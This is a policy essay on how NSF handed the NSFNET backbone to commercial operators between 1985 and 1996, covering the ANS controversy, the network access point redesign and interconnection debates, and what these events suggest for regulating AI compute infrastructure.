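# What the Internet's Move to Commercial Control Teaches AI Infrastructure Policy

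## The two infrastructures and why they are compared

The internet is a system of separately owned computer networks that exchange traffic under common technical rules. The United States government paid for much of its early development, first through DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, and from the mid-1980s through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research. NSF's network, NSFNET, became the national backbone, a high-capacity network that carried long-distance traffic between smaller ones. According to NSF's *Birth of the Commercial Internet*, NSFNET connected around 2,000 computers in 1986 and more than 2 million by 1993. NSF retired the network on 30 April 1995, and commercial backbones took over.

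AI infrastructure consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them, which the industry collectively calls "compute". Companies use compute to train AI models and then to run them for customers. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

People on opposite sides of the American debate over AI regulation cite the 1990s as precedent. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026) collects essays from both camps. One contributor, Reed Hundt, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, when the 1996 Act became law, and he wants an AI commission modelled partly on it. Jamison replies that such an agency's rules would keep a fast-changing industry from changing. Thierer told a House subcommittee that Congress had let digital technology be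 "born free" in the 1990s and should now do the same for AI (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025).

These arguments often conflate separate events. The Telecommunications Act cannot explain how the backbone came under private control, because it became law after NSF had retired its backbone, and most of the Act's detailed rules concerned telephone and cable companies. Different rules and officials governed the backbone, the domain name system (the internet's address book) and the telephone lines that people used to dial in.

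### One message, several networks

When a researcher at the University of Michigan emailed a colleague in California in 1990, the sender's computer cut the message into small blocks of data called packets. Two sets of rules, known together as TCP/IP, governed the rest of the trip. The Internet Protocol (IP) worked like a postal envelope and address, as Greenstein put it in *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations* (2011), and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) contained the procedures for resending missing packets. The packets could take different paths and so go around a cut line, which is one reason the military paid for the idea. A telephone call of that era followed a preset route through the phone company's switches and ended if a line on that route was cut.

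The packets start on the local campus network and pass to a regional network. Michigan's was Merit, which linked the University of Michigan with Michigan State and Wayne State. Merit hands the packets to the NSFNET backbone, which carries them across the country to another regional network, which delivers them to the colleague's campus and machine. Kesan and Shah, in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001), describe this as a three-level hierarchy with a backbone that NSF paid for entirely. Because one publicly funded network was at the top, there was no general market in the exchange of traffic between carriers.

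In 1996, several companies owned backbones, and the two universities in the email example might well have been customers of different ones. The two backbones had to connect somewhere, usually at an exchange point, a building where both owners kept equipment and ran a cable between them. NSF sponsored a set of public exchange points, which it called network access points, so that competing backbones could connect.

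Interconnection means the physical link between networks and the terms on which traffic crosses it. Under peering, two network owners exchange traffic, originally without payment. Under transit, one owner pays another to carry traffic to the rest of the internet. In *The Actually Existing Internet*, Mullally (2024) explains how this difference led to a ranking of networks. Owners of "tier 1" networks reach the whole internet through peering and charge their customers for transit. Tier 2 owners also have customers but must buy some transit from networks above them, and tier 3 owners have no peering agreements. Owners in the lower tiers therefore pay companies that may also be their competitors.

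Who pays whom depends largely on the network effect, the gain in a service's value to each user as more users join. Suppose one network has 90 users and another has 10. While the two are connected, every user can reach 99 others. If the link goes down, each user of the larger network can still reach 89 others, but each user of the smaller one can reach only 9. Both owners lose something, but the larger network's owner can tolerate the loss and the smaller network's owner probably can't, so the larger owner has more bargaining power over price. Kesan and Shah think this is roughly what happened after 1995, and they blame the government for not requiring backbone owners to interconnect on nondiscriminatory terms.

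### One question, several suppliers

The AI supply chain is easiest to follow from the user's end. Someone types a question into an application, such as a chatbot or a bank's customer service page. The application forwards the text to a model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers that its developer has tuned on huge quantities of text and other data. To produce a reply, a computer runs the question through calculations that use these numbers, and repeats the process for each fragment of the answer.

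The arithmetic happens on chips in a data centre, which needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. The model's developer may own the data centre, but more often it rents capacity from a cloud service, a business that sells computing by the hour or by the amount used. The largest owners of data centres, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and companies such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture them. One company can work at several of these levels. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents them out, trains models and puts the models into its own products, so it can supply companies that it also competes with.

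Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the chain more finely, into seven kinds of actor, adding data suppliers, the platforms that help applications reach people, and end users. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision systems, and the press called all of it "AI legislation". Curl and Rozenshtein drew their map because they want lawmakers to name the harm they have in mind and then the actor best placed to prevent it. They also warn that rules become blunter the further up the chain they apply. A restriction on chips affects every use of those chips, including harmless ones, while a rule for lenders who use AI affects only lending.

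### Two readings of the 1990s

One reading credits market experimentation and official restraint. NSF's acceptable use policy had limited NSFNET to supporting research and education, so hardly anyone had tried to do business on it, which Greenstein counts as a drawback of public management. Once the limit was gone, companies tried online shops, auctions, advertising and subscriptions, and many failed. The share of American households online still rose from 18.6 percent in 1997 to 41.5 percent in 2000. Mueller (2016), in *How Privatization and Competition Freed the Web*, ranks NSF's judgment about when to give up the backbone among the agency's greatest successes, and sees the value of decentralised decisions as the main lesson. Thierer puts more weight on restraint. "The best thing about the Telecom Act was what it did not do," he writes in Jamison's volume, meaning that Congress aimed its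 rules at older industries and left online services largely alone.

On the other reading, the government gave away a public asset and got nothing for it. The NSFNET programme cost NSF over $200 million, and Kesan and Shah say other public bodies probably put in more than $2 billion. Ben Tarnoff, a technology worker who wrote a critical history of the internet, told Laczó (2022), in *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?*, that NSF handed the network over "with no conditions, no compensation, no rules". He told Hendrix (2022), in *Internet for the People*, that privatization was the plan all along and that the open questions were when and on what terms. His main example of other terms is a bill from Senator Daniel Inouye that would have reserved up to 20 percent of telecommunications capacity for public uses, free of charge to institutions such as libraries. Tarnoff says telecom lobbyists defeated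 it by presenting full private control as the only way to bring the internet to the public.

Greenstein's evidence gives little support to the view that the government simply got out of the way. It also limits Tarnoff's "no rules", which may describe how NSF let go of its network but doesn't describe the industry that took over. Greenstein calls the claim that government played a minimal part after 1995 "fatuous at best". Federal rules known as Computer II required telephone companies to accommodate the small firms that sold dial-up internet access, against the wishes of the companies' managers. Those rules grew out of common carriage, the old duty to serve everyone on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. When the telecoms company WorldCom sought to merge with its rival MCI, officials made the two sell assets first, so that one owner would not hold a large part of the backbone.

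Kesan and Shah take a position between the two readings. They assume that privatization was right and that its purpose was competition, but they criticize nearly everything about how officials carried it out. They argue that NSF favoured its existing contractors, took important decisions without public notice, and treated the handover as an end in itself. It also redesigned the network in a way that suited large backbone owners and set no interconnection rule to offset their advantage. Kesan and Shah put this last fault under the heading of "Code", a term from legal scholarship for hardware and software that constrain behaviour much as a law does.

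Kesan and Shah expect a properly competitive market to serve the public, whereas Tarnoff doubts that more competition would solve the deeper problems. He points out that Facebook developed its focus on capturing users' attention while it was still a small company competing for market share. Because Kesan and Shah take privatization as given, their article can't settle whether a partly public internet would have turned out better. It is much more useful on the narrower question of whether NSF could have got better terms.

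### Policy levers and the test for a lesson

A policy lever is a specific power a government can use to shape an industry. Seven kinds recur in the two histories.

| Lever | What a government does with it | Example from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Attaches conditions to public money or to the right to run a public service | NSF's acceptable use policy |
| Network design | Picks a technical layout that favours one market structure over another | The redesign of the backbone for several competing owners |
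| Reserved public capacity | Keeps part of a private system for public uses | Inouye's bill, which failed |
| Access duties | Makes an owner serve rivals, or all comers, on fair terms | The Computer II rules |
| Structural separation | Keeps the owner of an essential input out of the markets that depend on it, or makes it use a separate company | The 1984 breakup of AT&T, which split local from long-distance service |
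| Merger review | Blocks a merger or demands a sale of assets | The sale before WorldCom's merger with MCI |
| Safety rules | Sets standards for security, privacy or dangerous uses | Mostly unused: Kesan and Shah say officials ignored security and privacy in the redesign |

A government can have a power for years without using it. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, for instance, lets American authorities challenge a merger that may substantially lessen competition, without proving that it already has. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* treats this as an existing power over the AI market, and adds that enforcers may hesitate to go beyond the precedents they set with consumer internet companies.

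A decision from the 1990s can inform AI policy only if it meets three conditions. First, officials must have had the legal power to act and an occasion to use it, because in hindsight it is easy to wish for a rule that nobody was in a position to write. The interconnection requirement that Kesan and Shah wanted seems to meet this condition, since NSF was already redesigning the network.

Using or neglecting the lever must also have changed the outcome, which is usually the hardest part to show. The economist John Mayo, another contributor to Jamison's volume, cautions that the 1996 Act coincided with rapid technological change, which makes its effects difficult to isolate. Mueller notes that governments around the world were opening their telecommunications markets in the same period, so American choices can't fully explain what followed, good or bad. Anyone who credits light regulation with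 the internet's growth likewise needs to show that officials might plausibly have regulated more heavily, and that the internet would have grown more slowly if they had.

Lastly, the comparison requires that the same cause operate in AI. Backbone owners drew bargaining power from network effects, because an email to another company's customer needed a link between two networks. A question to a chatbot needs no such link, since one provider's chips can answer it alone. Thierer holds that AI systems have both strong network effects and strong economies of scale, meaning that the cost of each unit falls as volume grows. If economies of scale are the main source of AI providers' power, an interconnection rule copied from the backbone would not address it. Rules about who controls a scarce input might fit better. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) leans that way, emphasizing how incumbents'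 control of essential facilities can shut out competitors. Ownership also differs, since NSF had its own network to hand over, whereas private companies built most of the data centres behind today's models.

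## A public backbone and its first commercial seller, 1985–1992

NSF built its backbone to give scientists access to supercomputers. A panel it convened in 1982 had reported that American researchers needed better access to fast machines, and by 1984 the agency was setting up supercomputer centres and planning a network to link them to universities. In 1985 it hired Dennis Jennings to lead the NSFNET programme. Jennings decided that the network should carry all research traffic, not just supercomputer work, and organised it into three levels, with a backbone connecting regional networks and regional networks connecting campuses. He also chose TCP/IP, which NSF made compulsory.

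According to Kesan and Shah, TCP/IP was the only protocol available at the time that no company owned. Many older networks ran on a manufacturer's own protocol and had trouble exchanging traffic with anyone else's. Had NSF picked one of those, universities would probably have depended on its owner for equipment. Instead, at least half a dozen American companies were selling packet switches by 1992, according to House testimony that year by Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division (in Habermann, Hood and colleagues, 1992, *Management of NSF Network*). Wolff said that the most widely used switch before NSFNET had cost $120,000 and handled 56,000 bits per second, while a switch that handled 1.5 million bits per second now cost under $10,000. He was defending his own programme, and computer hardware was getting cheaper anyway, so the TCP/IP requirement can't explain all of the improvement.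 Stronger evidence of its effect is that two large science networks, one American and one European, gave up their own protocols for ones compatible with NSFNET's.

### Merit, IBM and MCI

The first backbone opened in 1986 and soon became congested, so in 1987 NSF invited bids for a faster one. It received six proposals and rejected three as technically unresponsive. The remaining bidders asked for $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. NSF chose the $14 million bid, although it did not have the best technical score. The bid came from Merit, the Michigan universities' network, with IBM and the long-distance telephone company MCI as partners. Merit managed the project, MCI supplied the lines, and IBM supplied software and routers, the machines that direct packets. Kesan and Shah attribute the low price to promises of cost sharing: about $5 million in discounts from MCI, $5 million from the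 State of Michigan and $10 million in equipment and services from IBM.

NSF and Merit signed a five-year cooperative agreement, a federal funding instrument looser than an ordinary procurement contract. NSF could extend or modify the agreement, approve new subcontracts and add money as the work went on. This flexibility helps explain how the agency could later rearrange the whole operation by letter.

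The new backbone went into service in July 1988, with 13 sites and lines that carried 1.5 million bits per second. Wolff testified that by March 1992 traffic had grown more than fiftyfold and NSF's five-year cost had doubled to $28 million. Merit and its partners were then moving the traffic to T3 lines, which were thirty times as fast.

### Research and education only

The backbone had an acceptable use policy from its first year (Wolff, 1993). From 1988 it allowed traffic that supported "scientific research and other scholarly activities", and from June 1990 it allowed traffic that supported research and education in and among academic institutions. Under both versions, permission depended on the traffic's purpose, so commercial senders could use the backbone for permitted purposes.

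Kesan and Shah give the example of Lexis, a commercial database of legal materials. It could serve law students over the backbone because that supported education, but not Apple's legal department, because that would have been commercial use. The database, the wires and perhaps even the search could be identical in the two cases.

Commercial email was connected to the internet as an experiment. Vinton Cerf, who had helped design TCP/IP and MCI's email service, MCI Mail, persuaded federal officials to let MCI Mail exchange messages with the internet, arguing that researchers would benefit from being able to write to more people. According to Cerf (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, he had permission in 1988 and made the connection in the summer of 1989. This accounts for the different dates in Kesan and Shah, who put the experiment in 1988, and Route Fifty's *Remembering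 MCI Mail* (2007), which gives July 1989 and cites a trade newspaper's report from the time. Other services, including CompuServe, then got permission too. NSF set narrow terms. According to Wolff (1991), in *Forwarded from PACS-L Digest*, customers of MCI and CompuServe could not write to each other across the internet, neither company could use it to carry its own internal traffic, and internet users paid nothing.

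Other cases required judgment. After a self-spreading program, the "internet worm", attacked machines across the network, the computer maker Silicon Graphics asked whether it could send its customers fixes over the internet. Although this was plainly a company serving its customers, NSF said yes. Wolff (1991), in *one commercial site's interpretation of NSFNET restrictions*, called the request "public-spirited and eminently sensible".

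NSF had no practical way to read everyone's mail, so the policy relied largely on good faith. Wolff later said in *Intra/Inter* that he was struck by how far people had gone to obey it. But Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, told the 1992 subcommittee that individuals could break the rule by email with impunity, while businesses that might have offered services openly stayed away because they couldn't tell what NSF would allow. Eric Hood, speaking for FARNET, an association of research networks, compared the rule to keeping two telephones on every desk, one for educational calls and one for commercial ones.

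### How the rule made a market

In March 1990 NSF and a congressional research office sponsored a workshop at Harvard on the internet's commercial future. The workshop's report, *Commercialization of the Internet* (Kahin, 1990), described a side effect of the public backbone. Regional networks could use it at no charge, so a company that wanted to sell long-distance internet service had to compete with the free backbone for the largest group of existing users.

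Businesses could not use the free backbone for most of what they wanted to do. According to Kesan and Shah, NSF understood that keeping commercial traffic off its network would encourage companies to build others. It also urged the regional networks to find paying customers, whose fees would spread the costs. In 1989 William Schrader and Martin Schoffstall, both from New York's regional network, borrowed against their houses and started Performance Systems International (PSI). By March 1992 PSI served 1,500 organisations. UUNET and CERFnet sold similar services. In February 1991 the three companies agreed to connect their networks at a shared facility, the Commercial Internet Exchange (CIX). Members paid the same fixed fee, did not charge each other for traffic and allowed traffic for any purpose.

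The acceptable use policy gave private backbone owners a group of customers whom the subsidised network couldn't take from them, at no cost to NSF. But the policy can't be credited with creating this industry, because UUNET was in business before NSFNET existed and companies would presumably have wanted the internet anyway.

Wolff welcomed the result. At the Harvard workshop he had distinguished commercialization, which meant letting commercial users and suppliers onto the network, from privatization, which meant ending the federal role in providing or subsidising it. When someone on a mailing list asked why anyone would need NSFNET once every regional network had joined a commercial exchange, Wolff (1991) replied that they wouldn't, and wrote, "I call it privatization."

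### ANS and the letter of September 1990

By 1990 the backbone's operators also wanted commercial customers. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2*, a history of these years, the companies told NSF that the faster T3 lines would need more private investment, which they could justify only if they could sell some of the capacity. In June 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI notified Wolff that they were forming a not-for-profit corporation, Advanced Network and Services (ANS). Merit would keep its agreement with NSF and hire ANS to run the backbone.

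Wolff approved the plan in a letter of 10 September 1990, and added that ANS could attach "new users, including commercial users" to the backbone. *Conditions of NSFnet privatization apparently not Enforced* (Cook, 1994) quotes the two conditions he set. Commercial users had to pay at least the full average cost of their connection and traffic, and ANS had to spend the money on improving the network, so that service to researchers did not suffer. The partners announced the new company in mid-September, but neither they nor NSF announced that it had permission to sell commercial access.

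ANS then ran two networks, with separate rules and customers, on one set of equipment. As Wolff (1991) told the mailing list the following April, ANS and NSF "share physical plant, but have logically distinct nets". The same lines and routers carried NSFNET, where the acceptable use policy applied, and ANSNet, where it didn't. Congestion on ANSNet also affected researchers on NSFNET.

Douglas Van Houweling, who chaired ANS and sat on Merit's board, told the House subcommittee that the government had transferred no assets to the company. ANS owned the routers and leased the lines. That may well be true, but competitors were complaining about the exclusive right NSF had given ANS to send commercial traffic through the connection points between the backbone and the regional networks, which served most of the internet's users. PSI could pass research traffic to the backbone but could not use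 it to reach a regional network's users for commercial purposes.

On 30 May 1991 ANS set up a for-profit subsidiary, ANS CO+RE, because a charitable corporation could not freely sell commercial access and because IBM and MCI could invest more easily in a business. It signed its first commercial customer that September. A competitor asked NSF for its agreements with ANS, and NSF released them, by Schrader's account in December 1991, about fifteen months after Wolff's letter.

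The case of Dialog, a large commercial database, shows how the privilege worked in practice. Schrader testified that ANS persuaded Dialog to connect as a commercial-only service, then used it to attract regional networks, since a network that hadn't signed ANS's terms could not reach Dialog. Few signed, and when Dialog found that it could reach fewer than 5 percent of internet users, it agreed to follow NSF's rule and carry only research traffic. Wolff (1991) attributed the difficulty to Dialog, writing that a researcher's search was acceptable but the company wouldn't guarantee that all its traffic was of that kind. The two accounts are compatible, and under either one, being the only legal seller of commercial access was worth less than it looked, because ANS still needed regional networks to accept the traffic.

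In late 1991 the members of CIX asked ANS to connect, but ANS refused their standard terms, under which members charged each other nothing. It wanted to be paid by traffic volume. Kesan and Shah find the refusal understandable, because once ANS had joined, any CIX member could have offered its customers what only ANS could sell. ANS CO+RE connected provisionally in June 1992 and formally joined in February 1994.

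### The hearing and the Inspector General

Representative Rick Boucher's science subcommittee heard the complaints on 12 March 1992. The witness statements in Habermann and colleagues show how far apart the parties were. Schrader accused NSF of privatizing a federal resource in secret and without bids. He said NSF's payments had risen from about $4 million a year to $10 million, and that it had paid in full for 15 months while fewer than half of the T3 sites worked. He also said the parties' interests overlapped, since Van Houweling had negotiated for Merit with a subcontractor that he himself chaired, and ANS had hired Merit back to do some of the work. Kapor, who chaired CIX, was milder, calling the arrangement "well-intentioned" but saying it had given ANS an advantage in the market.

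Both men spoke for ANS's competitors. Witnesses from the universities disagreed with them. Hood called NSF's work exemplary, and Michael Roberts of EDUCOM, a university computing association, denied that a federal agency had any duty to guarantee companies a place in a market. Wolff pointed to regular oversight meetings and to an expert panel that had rated Merit's performance "excellent". But the panel had met at the eighteen-month mark, before ANS existed, so its rating has no bearing on the deal in dispute.

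Wolff said that he could not loosen the acceptable use policy. NSF's lawyers considered it the most liberal reading that the agency's founding statute allowed. A revision published by NSFNET (1992) in June still allowed only open research and education. Boucher therefore tried to change the statute. He first proposed to abolish the policy, and in October 1992 Congress passed a narrower amendment that let NSF support other uses if they would "tend to increase the overall capabilities of the networks" for research and education. Since more users generally meant more money and more capacity, almost any business could meet that test.

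Boucher also asked NSF's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, to examine the ANS arrangement. In their March 1993 review, investigators found so little documentation of the decision to allow commercial access that they had to reconstruct the reasoning from interviews two years later. They found no sign that Wolff's superiors, outside experts or the National Science Board, NSF's governing body, had reviewed the decision. They wrote that NSF should have announced it and that these gaps reduced their confidence in it.

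The investigators objected to NSF's procedure but accepted that the agency could let commercial traffic onto the backbone. Cook, one of NSF's harshest critics, acknowledged that the Inspector General found Wolff had acted appropriately in opening it to commercial users, and *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* summarises the finding as haste without malice or corruption. The investigators left open whether a better process would have produced a better deal.

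### Did ANS subsidise the public network?

ANS and its partners defended their privileges partly by arguing that they were paying for most of the backbone. Van Houweling told the subcommittee that they put in more than four dollars for every dollar from NSF. Gordon Cook, an independent reporter, checked ANS's claim to be the larger contributor against the documents it had to file as a tax-exempt organisation. He found that ANS had contributed 4 percent more than the federal government on the most generous reading, and had made a profit on NSFNET on a stricter one.

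| Estimate | What it covers | Partners' dollars per NSF dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges itemised by Kesan and Shah | The 1987 bid | 1.4 |
| Kahin | Yearly backbone costs in 1990, before ANS | at least 2.3 |
| Van Houweling's testimony | The backbone service up to 1992 | more than 4 |
| Cook's most generous reading, reported by Kesan and Shah | ANS's tax-exempt filings | 1.04 |

The figures cover different periods, but much of the gap probably comes from how the partners valued gifts in kind. IBM gave equipment and MCI gave discounts, so the value of their gifts depended on the prices assumed. Schrader testified that IBM's routers were counted as contributions of about $100,000 per site when commercial ones would have cost $25,000. He was a competitor and may have exaggerated. Even so, published figures for donated equipment are not very reliable unless someone independent has priced it.

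Before 1990 the partners very likely did bear a large share of the costs. The claim that ANS did so is much weaker. When the company started, all of its operating revenue, $9.3 million, came from the government, its only customer. ANS had promised to sell connections to large companies and use the proceeds to support education, but Cook found that federal spending on the backbone never fell as a result. If his stricter reading is right, taxpayers were subsidizing ANS, one competitor in a new market, rather than the reverse.

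### What NSF could have done

NSF had a good deal of freedom in how it handled the transition. McKnight (2009) argued in a mailing-list exchange that the agency was only following orders, because Congress had required commercialization and set the date. But the passage of the 1990 bill that Kahin quotes set no date for handing the network over to industry. Its 1996 deadline was for establishing a faster national research network. The bill would have phased the network out "when commercial networks can meet the networking needs of American researchers", which left the timing and terms to officials. Greenstein, whom McKnight was answering, stressed that other organisations already owned most of the internet and that NSF's charter did not allow it to set out to create an industry. Those are fair reasons not to expect NSF to have governed the whole internet, but they did not limit what it could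 ask of its own contractor.

The easiest remedy would have been for NSF to publish the September letter on the day Wolff signed it, so that competitors could have objected before ANS had any commercial customers. The agency did better the next time, using *NSFNET Backbone recompetition* (Wolff, 1992) to invite public comment on its plans for replacing the backbone before it asked for bids.

NSF could also have put commercial access out to bid. Competition had saved it a lot of money in 1987, and nobody had bid then for the new and valuable right to sell commercial access. Merit's winning proposal did include an option for T3 lines, which was an argument for upgrading the backbone without a new competition. Late in 1991 the National Science Board approved a new competition for the backbone, but it also let NSF extend Merit's agreement by up to 18 months beyond November 1992, during which ANS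 would keep its position.

A contract clause on commercial use was the most promising of these powers, and NSF used it only in part. The September letter set conditions on price and reinvestment but none on access for other companies. Schrader asked Congress either to take away ANS's right to sell commercial access or to give its competitors the same right at no charge. NSF also did not check whether ANS was meeting the conditions it had set. In December 1993 Cook filed a freedom of information request for evidence that ANS was meeting them. NSF replied that it had no documents from ANS showing that commercial users paid their full cost, and no listing of what ANS had received or how it had spent the money.

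It is harder to show that these omissions did lasting damage to competition. ANS had few commercial customers by the spring of 1991 and expected to win most of its business from the regional networks. Its rivals kept growing, and over 3,000 companies were reachable through CIX by the time of the hearing. The effect on NSF was clearer, since it responded to the criticism by planning for several competing backbones instead of one.

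That plan made connections between backbones a public question, and witnesses had already disagreed about it in March 1992. Hood asked Congress to favour procurement rules requiring suppliers to guarantee connections to one another. Kapor expected carriers to arrange connections among themselves and said the internet's operators had always done so, but CIX and ANS were still negotiating. NSF was about to write new agreements and could have included Hood's condition in them.

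## Redesigning the network for competing owners, 1991–1996

When NSF set out to replace its backbone, the White House and Congress had given it a goal but no instructions for reaching it. Senator Al Gore introduced a bill in 1986 that required the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to study supercomputing and high-speed networks. The office's 1987 report found American networks inadequate for science, warned that Europe and Japan were moving ahead, and outlined three stages of faster lines. A second report, in 1989, turned the stages into a plan. According to Kesan and Shah, it said the last stage would include "a specific, structured process" for making the network a commercial service. The report did not describe the process or make any agency responsible for it.

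NSF's William Wulf told Congress that year that the report was unclear on how to privatize the network and that NSF would pay for studies. A committee of the federal agencies that ran research networks also wanted industry to take over but was unsure how. When Gore asked a Sprint executive in 1991 whether a commercial transition was acceptable, the executive was happy with the idea but wanted clearer objectives and a roadmap.

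The High Performance Computing Act of 1991 at least gave NSF a standard to work to. Like the 1990 bill, it made the handover depend on whether commercial networks could meet researchers' needs. Kapor (1992) reminded the House subcommittee in *Kapor's Full Testimony (long)* that the act also called for network services to be provided in a way that "fosters and maintains competition". NSF could have cited that phrase to support almost any condition meant to keep the market open.

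### Gore's change of position

Gore always expected companies to own the network eventually, but he changed his mind about who should pay for it at the start. In 1991 he wanted the government to fund a new national network for five years, while the Bush administration wanted the government to design it and industry to pay. At a summit in late 1992, AT&T's chief executive, Robert Allen, accused Gore of proposing that the government build the "information superhighway". Gore denied ever suggesting this, and later promised that the private sector would build and mostly pay for such networks.

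Kesan and Shah date this promise to 21 December 1992, which may be a year too early, and note that four telephone companies gave the Democratic National Committee $90,000 on the same day. The timing looks suspicious but doesn't show that the money influenced the decision. Gore's bills had provided for a handover to commercial networks since 1989, and NSF announced its plan for competing backbones in November 1991, before the summit. Gore's change of position mattered mainly because he had been the best-placed supporter of a publicly funded successor, and no comparable politician argued for one afterward.

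### The planning workshops

NSF held three workshops to settle the details. About thirty people attended the first, an invitation-only meeting at Harvard in March 1990. Their employers included AT&T, IBM, MCI, Merit, PSI, UUNET, several federal agencies, New York State's utility regulator, a handful of universities and a group of research libraries. None came from a consumer organisation, school or public library. The second workshop, that November, was open to anyone who could pay between $750 and $1,500. The third, in Montana in August 1991, brought together the regional networks' trade association, backbone companies and telephone companies, which two years earlier had considered academic networking too risky and unprofitable.

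Kesan and Shah found only one public interest group that took part in the redesign, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties organisation headed by Mitchell Kapor. EFF largely equated the public interest with a competitive market, and Kapor also chaired CIX, the association of ANS's competitors. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility published its proposals only in 1994, after NSF had fixed the design. NSF had invited written comments from anyone in 1992, so such groups were not shut out. Kesan and Shah think most of them didn't realise how much was at stake.

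At the first workshop, Wolff proposed moving the subsidy from network providers to users. NSF was paying Merit to run a backbone that regional networks used for free. If NSF gave the money to universities instead, they could choose their own suppliers, and companies would have to compete for their business. The resulting networks would be private, so NSF's acceptable use policy would not apply to them. Kapor recommended much the same thing to Congress two years later. The scheme worked rather like a voucher. Technically, it required that customers of each backbone be able to reach customers of the others, because otherwise universities could not choose freely between them.

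### The four parts of the new design

In November 1991, NSF published a "Project Development Plan" to replace the single backbone with several competing ones. In it, NSF acknowledged that network operators widely agreed the agency should not favour the incumbent, ANS.

The first part of the design, the network access points, let backbones connect to one another. Federal, research and commercial networks could each run a line to one of these sites and exchange traffic there. Wolff described the sites as open to all such networks and added that backbone owners could still connect elsewhere under private arrangements. CIX had shown that the idea could work. But connecting to an access point did not guarantee that a network could exchange traffic, because each of the other networks there could refuse its traffic.

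Once several companies carried traffic, each had to know which destinations it could reach through each of the others, and one company's error could misdirect another's packets. A routing arbiter, which Kesan and Shah compare to a traffic cop, was meant to keep this routing information consistent. NSF paid for it in full from July 1994 to March 1998, after which Merit sold routing services to the operators of exchange points.

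The third part was a new research backbone, the very high speed Backbone Network Service, or vBNS. NSF planned it for a small group of researchers whose work needed unusually fast connections, at first mainly between supercomputer centres. The solicitation, as quoted by Cook (1994), suggested that regional networks might arrange special connections for members with "meritorious high bandwidth network applications". Everyone else at a university would use the commercial internet.

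The last part was the regional networks, which lost their free backbone and had to buy long-distance service from a company. An email from Michigan to California now crossed an exchange point if the two regional networks had hired different companies.

The result looks much like the American telephone system after 1984, in which local carriers bought access to competing long-distance carriers. Kesan and Shah cite Janet Abbate's history *Inventing the Internet* (1999) as reporting that an interviewee, Robert Morris, suggested NSF's managers probably had that model in mind. His guess is plausible given how many telephone companies were involved.

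### From the draft to the shutdown

In June 1992 the National Science Foundation issued a *Request For Public Comment* on whether the plan was feasible. The accompanying draft (National Science Foundation, 1992) proposed just two awards. One would go to an organisation that would oversee all the access points and act as routing authority, and the other to a company that would run the vBNS. More than thirty firms submitted over 200 pages of comments. Many worried that a few companies would get everything, and they wanted a more competitive design.

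The National Science Foundation largely gave the companies what they asked for. Its final call for bids, *Network Access Point Manager, Routing Arbiter, Regional Network Providers*, issued on 6 May 1993, separated the routing job from the access points and let more companies own parts of the system. The final design had no central management, so no single overseer could set one standard for all the access points. The companies probably didn't mind this drawback.

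In February 1994 NSF chose Sprint to run the New York access point, MFS the one in Washington, Ameritech the one in Chicago and Pacific Bell the one in California. MCI won the vBNS. Sprint also sold backbone service, so it would run an exchange point that its competitors needed. NSF did not require it to separate the two businesses.

The regional networks were supposed to leave the old backbone by October 1994. None did, but all moved to commercial suppliers over the next six months, and NSF retired NSFNET on 30 April 1995. In August 1996 NSF announced that it would also stop sponsoring the four access points, which passed entirely to their private operators. One NSF official had expected the whole transition to take "18 months or sooner", but it took more than six years from the first workshop.

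### NASA and performance requirements

Several replies to the 1992 draft warned NSF about specific omissions. These replies are the best evidence of what NSF could have done differently, because it received them nine months before issuing the final terms.

Milo Medin, who helped run NASA's science network, asked NSF to rewrite the section on the access points and routing to address performance explicitly. He wrote that leaving it out would be "sheer negligence". Science Applications International Corporation, a technology contractor, submitted three designs for an access point, depending on NSF's priorities for cost, performance and room for growth. NSF set no minimum performance requirements, and the public access points later became congested.

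NSF had the power to set performance standards for the operators because it was choosing them, funding them and writing their agreements. It could have required each operator to keep lost traffic below a stated level, or to add capacity when its equipment was nearly full. None of the comments that Kesan and Shah quote opposes such standards. The closest to an objection came from Ron Perry of the telephone company US West, who worried that NSF was conducting industrial policy by influencing how a commercial network developed. Brian Kahin, who directed Harvard's research project on information infrastructure, complained instead that NSF was increasingly reluctant to admit how much it was shaping that infrastructure.

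Operators would presumably have asked for more money to meet the requirements, and NSF would have needed staff to measure performance and enforce the terms. Medin himself described NSF's staff as "hopelessly overburdened" and thought the agency had supervised its existing contractor poorly. Even under the requirements, an operator could install a faster switch but couldn't make a backbone owner rent a bigger line to the building. NSF would have needed to place a separate obligation on the backbone owners for that.

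### Kapor's three routes to interconnection

Kapor (1991) had described such an obligation before NSF published its plan. In February 1991, he warned in *The Privatized NREN* that a company controlling the backbone could refuse to connect with its competitors in order to hurt them. He distinguished a customer's right to join a network from a carrier's duty to connect with other carriers on equitable terms. He wanted to secure the duty, and he saw three ways to do it.

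| Route | Who would impose it | Whom it would bind | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract duty | NSF, in the agreements that followed its deal with Merit and ANS | Companies that wanted NSF's money | It might lapse when the funding ended |
| Legal rule | The FCC, on the model of its access rules for telephone companies | Potentially every backbone owner | Constant oversight, and uncertain legal authority |
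| Binding industry agreement | The carriers themselves, under pressure from NSF | Companies that signed | The largest owner had the least reason to sign |

Kapor preferred the third. He thought NSF had "a great deal of leverage" during the transition and could use it to obtain written, public commitments without creating a heavily regulated industry, which he said nobody really wanted. By September, in *Building the open road*, Kapor (1991) had combined the contract and industry routes. NSF could make funding for backbone carriers conditional on their joining an agreement to exchange traffic, and an "Internet Exchange Association" would set the common rules.

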